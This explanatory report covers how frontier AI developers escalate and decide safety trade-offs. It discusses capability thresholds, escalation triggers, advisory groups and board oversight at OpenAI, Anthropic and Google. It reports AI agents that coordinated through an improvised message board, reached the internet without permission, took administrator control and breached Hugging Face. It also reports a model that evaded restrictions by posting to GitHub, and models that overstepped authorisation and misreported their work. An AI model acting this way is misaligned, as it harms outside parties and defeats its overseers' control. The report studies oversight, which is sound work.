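# How AI companies decide safety trade-offs at leadership level

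## What it means to settle safety trade-offs at leadership level

A safety trade-off is a choice in which a company must give up some safety to gain revenue, speed or model capability, or the reverse. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, face such choices constantly. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Engineers settle most of these choices, such as how long to run a test or which warning to look into first. Choices that are too expensive or too dangerous for engineers to settle go to the company's leadership, meaning the chief executive, the executives who report directly to that person, and the board of directors.

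Who decides matters because few people outside the company have a say before a release. Unlike drug makers, which need a regulator's approval to sell a new drug, AI developers can mostly release a model without one. OpenAI has written that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". Governments have started to impose duties on developers, and several companies have signed voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the company still decides whether to release a model.

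### Four kinds of trade-off

The clearest conflict is between a release date and testing time. Tests take weeks, fixing the problems they find takes longer, and competitors keep releasing models in the meantime. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). One was a security incident in July involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The other was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays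 to frontier research".

Companies face a similar choice with computing power, because a chip that is serving paying customers cannot run safety experiments or monitor another model at the same time. OpenAI estimated in the same post that monitoring a workload adds roughly 20% to its inference compute, the computing power used to run a model rather than train it. At that rate, a workload that occupies 10,000 chips needs about 2,000 more for monitoring, and those chips have to come from other uses. It is harder to find out how much computing power goes to safety research itself. OpenAI's post gives no figure, though The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that the company was increasing the amount it devotes to understanding how its systems reason.

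Making a model more efficient can also make it harder to monitor. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use software to monitor that text. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which a monitor can catch more reliably than one that doesn't. But written reasoning takes computing time and keeps customers waiting. A developer that trains a model to reach the same answers in fewer words gets a cheaper, faster product but has less text to monitor. When OpenAI tested whether Astra-class models could evade such monitors, it judged that the risk might be largely confined to tasks with little reasoning.

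Then there is persistence against permission. Customers want an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, to keep going when the work gets hard. The same drive can take it past what the user authorised. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", its tendency to give up on hard tasks, as NDTV Profit reported in *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. It still missed the company's standard for staying within its authorisation and for telling users accurately what it had done. OpenAI shelved the October release shortly before its developer conference. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, whom Rai (2026) quotes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. (Alignment means making a model behave as its developers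 and users intend.)

That is true over a few weeks but less clear over a year, since an agent that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is also a worse product. Leaders settling a trade-off also choose the period over which they count the losses.

### One release, followed upward

Suppose a company plans to release a model named Heron in three weeks. The example is invented, but its steps resemble those at real developers.

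The testers go first. They find that Heron can exploit software flaws almost well enough to cross a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards or a review. In 6 of 300 trial tasks, Heron also used a password without permission. Retraining and retesting would take six weeks. The testers provide evidence and are frank about its limits. For example, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would have had only about a 3% chance of appearing in 300 trials. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that the people who build a model often run its evaluations, and that their incentive to ship can lead them to play down a worrying result without meaning to.

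An advisory group of senior staff from several departments reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but does not decide. It turns the findings into options and states the drawbacks of each. For Heron, it might compare an on-time release, a release to vetted customers only, and a six-week delay, and recommend the second. Ideally, the group works from a safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Few safety cases in AI yet match those in aviation or nuclear power, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them "an aspirational north star".

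The chief executive then decides, and can move the release date, tell the sales team and find the testers more chips, which nobody lower down can do. The chief executive doesn't have to follow the recommendation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, leaders can approve or reject what the advisory group proposes. Suppose Heron's chief executive rejects the restricted release and decides to ship to everyone on time, with extra monitoring.

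A board committee learns that the chief executive departed from the recommendation and asks why. Its members are more detached from the decision, since none of them has spent the past year promising customers a launch. Some committees have further powers. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* describes one that can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

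An outside reviewer provides a judgement from someone the company does not employ and, if the terms allow, a public report. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, agreed in November 2026, for example, to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Under the conditions that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

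Only the testers, and perhaps the outside reviewer, look at Heron's raw results. Three hundred task logs become a page of findings, then a paragraph in the recommendation and possibly a line in the board's papers, and each person who shortens the account chooses what to leave out.

### The three lines of defence

Banks have worked on this problem for longer than AI companies, and they usually use the three lines of defence model. According to *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022), the model took hold after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which widespread failures of risk management had helped to cause. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) maintains the standard version, which it reissued in July 2026, mainly for boards.

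Operating managers, the first line, own the risks and run the controls from day to day. Specialists in fields such as risk and compliance form the second line, which supports, monitors and challenges the managers. Internal audit, the third line, takes no part in management and gives independent assurance that the managers' controls and the specialists' checks work. The board sits above all three. Managers and internal auditors report to it separately, so directors don't depend only on the executives they are supposed to oversee for information.

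For Heron, the product and research leads would be the first line, and the advisory group fits best among the specialists. Internal auditors would check whether the testers ran every test that the framework requires and whether the recommendation reached the chief executive as the group wrote it, but they would not judge whether Heron is safe. Schuett's 2023 article explains that the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report.

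In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% said that their organisation followed the model. Schuett found no high-quality studies that test whether it reduces risk. Critics say it is costly and gives false comfort. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya's version of the complaint: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The risk specialist Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, doubts that the 2026 text would change any decision a board makes.

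As far as outsiders can tell, most frontier AI developers have not adopted the full arrangement. Working from public information, Schuett found no sign that they had a chief risk officer or an internal audit function, although Google's parent company, Alphabet, does have internal auditors. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that outside checks extended beyond particular model tests and security certificates to governance. They argue that auditing governance, including release gates and the power to override them, costs less than auditing models and stays valid for longer, because decision rights seldom change. Governance audits may not stay valid that long in this industry, where in 2026 alone Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and OpenAI began rewriting its own.

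### The case for deciding at the top, and the case against

The main argument for sending these choices to leaders is that only they have the authority to act on them. A tester can recommend six more weeks of testing, but only someone who controls the budget and schedule can grant them. OpenAI's August pause needed a person with authority over research, security and product plans at once. The other argument is that a named chief executive has to answer for a decision afterwards, whereas nobody does if it is spread across a series of committees.

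Anthropic's experience suggests that using fixed rules instead of leaders' judgment creates problems too. Its safety framework used to include a commitment to pause if safeguards fell behind a model's abilities. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* why the company dropped this commitment in February 2026. One reason was that crossing a threshold would trigger very burdensome measures, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare the threshold crossed. Williams and Freund accept much of the company's reasoning, but they would have liked it to require board approval before releasing models above a certain capability, which would take little effort and make someone clearly accountable. Leaders who decide case by case still have an incentive to avoid burdensome measures, and there are fewer written commitments to hold them to.

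The case against settling safety trade-offs at leadership level is that the people who decide also answer for revenue. An entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), records that OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for monitoring catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups while preparing to sell shares to the public. The summary is machine-written, and reassigning duties is not abandoning them, but the episode shows that the people who check leadership keep their posts only as long as leadership allows. California's attorney general goes further in a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleging a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet.

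Leaders also receive filtered information. Schuett observes that outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they think the board wants to hear. Lower-level staff have strong reasons to find the safeguards adequate because a pause would cost so much. Internal audit is meant to bypass this filtering, though Schuett concedes that senior managers can capture the auditors too.

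OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra counts against the most pessimistic view of how leaders make these decisions, since the company gave up a planned launch of a model that was better at hard tasks. But it is weak evidence about the general pattern, because companies announce the releases they hold back and have little reason to announce the warnings they overrode. Moving the decision down the hierarchy would not help much, because the testers would still lack the budget. A more promising remedy is to leave the decision with leaders, have independent people supply some of the evidence, and give someone else the power to stop the leaders.

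Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are Delaware public benefit corporations, while Alphabet is an ordinary corporation. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. This status legally protects directors who accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but it does not require them to do so in any given case. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce the directors' duty to weigh the public purpose.

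### The questions to ask

Published safety frameworks are the natural place to start when judging how a company settles safety trade-offs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria, with risk governance as one of four headings. Anyone building or judging such an arrangement can begin with seven questions, and the Heron case shows why each matters.

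- What goes up? If no rule lists unauthorised password use as a reason for review, the manager with the launch date decides whether anyone senior hears of it.
- Who prepares the case? A summary by Heron's product team will differ from one by its testers.
- Who decides? The answer should be a named person or a body that votes.
- By what rule? "The risk is acceptable" and "the risk is no worse than our rivals'" can lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence.
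- Who can overrule the decision, and do they learn of it in time? A committee that hears about Heron after the launch can no longer prevent it.
- Who can object? A tester who thinks the summary is wrong needs a route that does not run through the person who wrote it.
- Who can check? It should be someone who can read the 300 logs and whom the chief executive cannot dismiss.

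## Which decisions have to reach leadership

Leaders can only weigh problems that reach them, so the rules about what to escalate matter as much as the rules about who decides. Companies write these escalation rules as triggers, which are events or findings that require a team to hand the matter to someone more senior. There are six obvious candidates: a model reaches a capability threshold, the company releases it, staff start using it in their own work, a large training run begins, somebody signs a major contract, or something goes wrong.

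Releases, signatures and the start of training runs are harder to ignore than thresholds and incidents, because they happen on a clear date, whereas someone has to declare that a threshold has been crossed or an incident has occurred.

### Capability thresholds

A threshold ties leaders' attention to danger, and it can apply long before anyone plans a launch. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI undertakes to hold back a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level it requires safeguards while the model is still in development, whatever the plans for release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems so widely trusted that they could carry out serious sabotage, and for the automation of research.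 Commitments to halt development when dangerous abilities outrun safeguards are common across the industry, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

It is hard to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic will treat its research threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Doubling is a high bar, because if effective computing scale (which combines more hardware with more efficient algorithms) grows ninefold in an ordinary year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double the rate. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

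Thresholds also measure what a model can do, which is a poor guide to what it tends to do. A model well below the hacking threshold may still cheat on a task or ignore an instruction, and leadership would not learn of this from a capability score.

### Release, and use inside the company

Release is the easiest trigger to enforce because it has a date, and outsiders can ask afterwards whether a review came first. OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal body, reviewed new models before release. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, regardless of what it is launching, in which it assesses the risks of its models and whether the benefits justify them. A release requires a separate analysis only when the new model is significantly more capable than those whose risks the company has already analysed in public.

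The gap is obvious when a company keeps its strongest models for internal use. Internal deployment means that a company's own staff and systems use a model, before or without a public release. Anthropic argues that, in the near term, sabotage is most plausible from AI systems that major AI companies use heavily themselves, because such a system could tamper with the training of its successors and the evidence about its own safety.

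In a milder case in July 2026, OpenAI paused internal deployment of an experimental model, built to work alone for long periods, after the model repeatedly tried to get around its restrictions. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reported that the model once posted to public GitHub repositories, although its instructions allowed it to use only the messaging service Slack. OpenAI later resumed limited internal use. Release rules would not have applied to any of this because the deployment was internal.

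Internal use has no launch day, though. A model can spread from one team to another and be writing much of the company's code three months later. A rule about internal deployment therefore has to define when deployment starts, and the two companies with the most detailed public rules do this very differently.

Anthropic's chief executive approves each Risk Report jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who carries out the company's scaling policy. The reports must cover any model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that it has an internal model that could pose risks of serious misalignment or research automation significantly beyond those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

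But the 30 days run from the determination, so a company that takes three months to decide has missed no deadline, even though its staff may have been using the model throughout. The next Risk Report must explain how the company decided to deploy the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable, but by then the decision is old. The officer must approve "relevant" deployment decisions beforehand, but the officer also makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy.

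OpenAI's rule, as the company described it in November 2026, applies earlier than Anthropic's and covers more. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. That timing is clearly better than Anthropic's, but the rule's weak point is who takes part. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group" and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation.

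"May" could mean that the group sometimes reviews these decisions or that it is allowed to. Either way, an employee can't tell whether skipping the group breaks a rule. "Reviewed with" is also looser than "reviewed by", since the people who made the determination could satisfy the requirement by discussing it with the group.

A blog post doesn't amend the *Preparedness Framework*, which gives the advisory group a firmer role. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the framework covers internal models and makes the group responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The campaign contrasts the *Preparedness Framework* with OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written for Californian and European law and applies largely to external deployment. Of the two,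 the newer framework is the one OpenAI can be penalized for breaching in California.

### Training runs and contracts

A large training run is the earliest point at which leaders could step in, and they usually have to approve the money and chips anyway. Anthropic once used a similar trigger. From October 2024, its policy called for a comprehensive assessment whenever effective computing power had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. Anthropic had lengthened that interval from three months because teams were testing often at the expense of testing thoroughly. The current policy ties assessments to the reporting schedule instead.

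A model's size is a crude measure of how dangerous it is. The model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face breach was an unreleased research model that OpenAI described as comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule based only on scale would have treated the two alike. A rule for which training runs must reach leadership has to account for what the training rewards and what the model can access while it runs, though these are harder to specify than a number of chips.

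Contracts get less attention than they deserve. A deal with a large customer or partner can fix dates, users and safeguards before anyone has tested the model it covers, and it is expensive to undo. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the safety framework. That check is narrow because the framework covers only catastrophic risks, and which contracts count as major is left to judgement. OpenAI's practice is unclear. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked the company to disclose whether the Safety and Security Committee had reviewed its contract with the Pentagon.

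### A partner launches first

Microsoft's deployment of GPT-4 in India shows why contracts belong on the list. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Microsoft had deployed the model there through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported that the episode was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's nonprofit board to briefly fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell also agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI handles safety better than Musk's AI company, xAI.

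The company responsible for the review did not control the launch. A rule that applies "before we release a model" can miss a partner's launch, so the model can reach users without anyone at the developer having decided anything. The partnership agreement has to bar the partner from giving users access to a model until the developer confirms in writing that its review is complete. This clause should also cover trials in a single country, because people persuade themselves that a limited rollout isn't really a release.

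### An exemption by word of mouth

In a deposition for the same lawsuit, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. She said this was incorrect, and when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth at the time, she answered no, as Futurism's *Under Oath* reported. She also testified that she made sure the model got its review.

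This is one executive's account of another, and it emerged in a lawsuit that OpenAI calls an attempt by Musk to undermine a competitor. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports her broader complaint that Altman "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. But the procedure was weak whatever his motives, because the model would also have skipped its review if he had honestly misunderstood the lawyers.

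The supposed exemption was a remark from one person to another. Nobody had to write it down, sign it or give a reason. It rested on the authority of lawyers, who can say whether the law requires a review but are not the obvious people to say whether a model is safe without one. The exemption failed because the person who heard the remark was senior enough to check it. A product manager told by the chief executive that legal has signed off will probably proceed with the launch.

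### The weeks before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. California's attorney general now cites the breach as one of 80 incidents in the lawsuit against OpenAI. Staff had seen signs of trouble since May. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew, and what they did |
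|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal software service. The service became an improvised message board. | OpenAI dates the first sighting by staff to late May. |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission. | An internal team saw message-board activity and instances of disallowed internet access. |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. | Responders traced it to a hacking test and to the message board. On-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required". |
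| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic crashed the service. | Responders opened a security incident, found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control, and took the service offline. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed on a rebuilt service. | The leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped that the message board existed or what it meant. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. | OpenAI did not detect it. |
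| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach. | OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents. | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. Response teams reported regularly to executive leadership. |

The June entry is the most instructive. The alarm worked and investigators found the right cause, including the message board, but they let the test continue. Although OpenAI hasn't explained the advice in any detail, a plausible reason is that the test was meant to measure hacking, so agents behaving like hackers looked like a sign that it was going well.

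Eight days later, the leaders handling the server crash did not know about the message board that the June responders had found, so they treated the crash as a security fault. Their staff fixed the vulnerability, and OpenAI notified the software's maker on 6 July. The tests restarted the next day, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July. No one was responsible for finding out why agents that were supposed to be isolated had been working together to get round their limits.

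OpenAI accepts much of this. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published by the company, says that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed, and that some signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report from the same day uses "could have" in the matching sentence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was blunter, saying that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

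It is unclear how far up the warnings went. The most senior people mentioned in OpenAI's account of the weeks before the restart are the "leaders responsible for incident detection and response", who are not necessarily executives reporting to Altman. It is not public whether the Safety and Security Committee knew of any of the warning signs before the breach. Not For Private Gain raised the question in September but could not answer it. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its disclosure of the incident that the committee was overseeing the review after the breach.

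The outside investigation cannot settle who knew what between late May and the restart, so that account rests almost entirely on OpenAI's word. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that after the restart roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own investigation process. OpenAI had asked for that window, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported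 that the company dictated the terms.

Since then the company has paused some training and built faster alarms. When it replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring, the security team was alerted about 30 minutes after the point at which the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. When a model in training reached the internet in September, the system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Detection has really improved, but it wasn't what failed on 27 June.

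### What the rules should contain

The India launch, the supposed exemption and the June advice all went wrong when someone had to decide whether a matter needed review. Four rules would have helped.

A written list of what must be escalated to leadership should cover models that the company never means to release, launches by partners, and bad behaviour by a model even when it harms nobody. That last item is easy to leave out. Anthropic's policy provides for prompt notice to the board when a staff report of noncompliance proves justified and involves a material safety risk, but a model can behave alarmingly without anyone having broken the policy. OpenAI is drafting triggers graded by severity, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Staff had seen both by 27 June. However, a list drawn up after an incident tends to fit that incident, and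 the next one may look different.

**A named person should rule on doubtful cases.** Anthropic gives this job to the Responsible Scaling Officer. An on-call engineer, or a manager who hears that legal has waived a review, then has one person to call. Independence matters more than the job title, so whoever rules should not own the launch date or the experiment. Anthropic's version is flawed because the officer who interprets the policy also approves decisions under it, and so can both decide whether a question arises under the policy and help to answer it.

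**Review by default.** When the list is unclear about a decision, that decision goes to leadership, and anyone who wants an exemption must put the reason in writing and sign it. OpenAI has adopted this logic for its most severe alerts. Responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas previously someone had to make the case for stopping. If such a rule had covered the June alert, the responders could hardly have called it false, because they had just confirmed its cause.

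Reviewing doubtful cases by default takes time and can overload leaders. Anthropic's trouble with its three-month testing cycle is a warning, because reviewers with too many cases start to skim. The advisory group could take the doubtful cases first and send leaders a short list of those it cleared, with its reasons. The chief executive would then stay out of most cases, and a board committee could still sample the record.

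**A deadline for escalating incidents.** OpenAI's 30-minute deadline is for pausing a run. The plan in its technical report sets no deadline for telling the chief executive or the board committee. Anthropic's policy uses the word "promptly". A limit in hours would be better, and the clock should start when any employee first sees the behaviour. If it starts when someone decides the behaviour is serious, the deadline won't help when people misjudge it. With a 24-hour limit from first sighting, OpenAI's leaders would have heard about the message board in late May, nearly six weeks before the tests resumed.

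Restarting a run needs its own approval, from someone more senior than the person who can stop it. OpenAI has said that it will make clearer who can do each. An engineer who stops a test by mistake loses the company a few days of work. Whoever let the tests resume on 7 July needed to have considered the June alert and the May sighting together.

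## Who prepares the case and who decides

Safety questions usually reach leadership in a document written by staff. Other staff may recommend an answer, and one or more executives then say yes or no. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind divide these jobs differently, and the differences matter most when testers are worried and the launch date is close.

### OpenAI: advice that the chief executive can reject

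OpenAI has published the most detail about how it decides on releases. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Before a release, staff run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. For a model that has reached a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, the risk that remains and any known gaps in the information. The framework doesn't say which team writes either report.

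Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. On the first report, the group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. On the second, it can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose different conditions. The group also has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model.

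The group only advises on the release itself. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. That person also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. The chair "makes any final decisions needed" for the group, so a recommendation can depend on the judgement of one person, whom the chief executive chose and may decline to reappoint.

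Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". This sensibly prevents the group from blocking a launch by failing to meet, a veto that nobody meant to give it. But the exception has no conditions, even though the framework already has a fast track for urgent cases and could have limited the exception to those.

OpenAI says it will document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. It also promises to publish its reasoning for going ahead with major releases. However, the framework doesn't require leaders who reject a recommendation to write down why, and people outside the company might not learn of the rejection.

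The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, urged OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the group. That would help, but less than it appears to, because a chief executive who still picked the group's members every year would have a reason to choose a chair unlikely to stop a launch. The change would have to come with longer terms and a board vote on appointments.

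### The August test of OpenAI's framework

In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached "Critical", the strictest level. That level had its first real test in August 2026. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking ability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Eleven days later, the company was still rewriting the framework.

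For hacking, the April 2025 text says that OpenAI should "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The August pause was narrower, since smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk. OpenAI itself said that the model "may" have reached the threshold, which leaves more room to continue development.

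Continuing small experiments might be right, since a company can't test safeguards on a model it has stopped working with. But a reader of the framework can't tell whether the partial pause followed the rule or was an exception to it, or who made that call. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision. People therefore didn't know whom to ask, which is the main thing a single accountable executive is supposed to make clear.

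The older document still matters while it is being rewritten. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, calls it "the foundation" of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks.

### OpenAI's vetoes over training

In late September OpenAI described a separate procedure for large reinforcement learning runs. It wrote that no such run should continue without structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case. Several senior leaders should review the documentation, and each should be able to veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, lists these leaders as the research lead or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

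OpenAI proposes to let its head of safety stop a training run, but its 2025 framework gives the head of safety no such power over a release. The Indian Express noted that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI may extend them, since it has said it is working on a framework to codify the practices, but for now the stronger check applies at a stage when no customers are waiting for the model.

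The three vetoes are also less separate than they appear from the holders' job titles. In July, OpenAI's safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, also reported to Glaese, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). If Glaese holds the research veto, one of the three people with a veto supervises another.

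### Anthropic: two signatures on a Risk Report

Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026, staff with the relevant expertise draft the Risk Report. Internal criticism of the draft goes into the file with it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve the report.

Attaching the criticism is the best feature of this process. At OpenAI the chief executive gets the advisory group's reasoning, which may understate disagreement within the group. At Anthropic the two people who sign can read the objections in the critics' own words, which makes it harder to claim later that nobody raised a problem.

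The second signature's value as a check depends on the signatory's independence. In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. A co-founder knows the models well and is harder to intimidate than a hired compliance manager, but also helps to build what the report assesses and has a large financial stake in the company. For outsiders judging the arrangement, who holds the post and who can remove that person matter more than whether the post exists.

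Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in February 2026, when it completely rewrote its policy. In its public log of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) describes them as quantifying risk across all its deployed models, whereas each earlier report assessed what one model could do. The new reports follow a set schedule, which should take some pressure off the drafters because a late chapter doesn't necessarily delay a launch. The drawback is that approving a periodic report isn't the same as approving a release.

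Anthropic put five versions of the policy into force between 24 February and 8 July, so an employee who learned the rules in March would have been out of date by May. One version, in April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for an outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic published marked-up copies of the spring revisions.

### Google: several councils and a launch forum

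Google has more bodies involved in these decisions than OpenAI or Anthropic, and says less about how they work together. New models go to Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, "which approves model releases", according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Products built on those models go through separate reviews, so a new version of Gemini and a new feature that relies on it can have different reviewers.

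Two other councils deal with safety more directly. In April 2025 Google DeepMind described its Responsibility and Safety Council as an internal group that reviews research, projects and collaborations against the company's AI principles. Two executives, Helen King and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, chaired it. Co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council, which analyses the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) and recommends safety measures.

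These councils get involved when a model reaches one of the warning levels in Google's safety framework and staff have to prepare a response plan. According to the rule quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, the plan goes for approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" the two councils "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council. "Such as" and "and/or" leave open which body must approve the plan, so a team with a worrying result could, without obviously breaking the rule, take it to whichever council seemed most likely to approve it.

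Google revised the framework in time for the launch of Gemini 3 and may have tightened that wording. It also published a report on how it had tested Gemini 3 against the framework's thresholds and why it judged the model safe to release. That report is useful evidence of Google's reasons, but it doesn't show who took part in the decision or whether anyone disagreed. The *Progress Report*'s paragraph on governance forums mentions neither safety council, so it is unclear how the councils' approval relates to the forum's.

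The AGI Futures Council is made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. It advises both groups on long-term questions such as technical safety, security, international standards and how to spread the benefits of AI, but it doesn't approve launches. Directors who sit on it presumably learn more about AI than they would from quarterly board papers. They also help write advice to their own board alongside managers whom that board is supposed to oversee.

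### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The frameworks that Meta, Microsoft and xAI published in 2025 are less detailed on this subject. Under Microsoft's framework, staff send a written recommendation to the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, and those executives then decide. It is the only one of the three frameworks that sets out what the recommendation must argue, including that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Meta's framework gives the decision to "a leadership team", which can approve a release, require more safeguards or ask for more testing. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it intended to assign a "risk owner" to areas such as hacking and loss of control. All three companies can revise these documents.

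### The chains side by side

"Not stated" in the table means that the company's account of its procedure doesn't answer the question.

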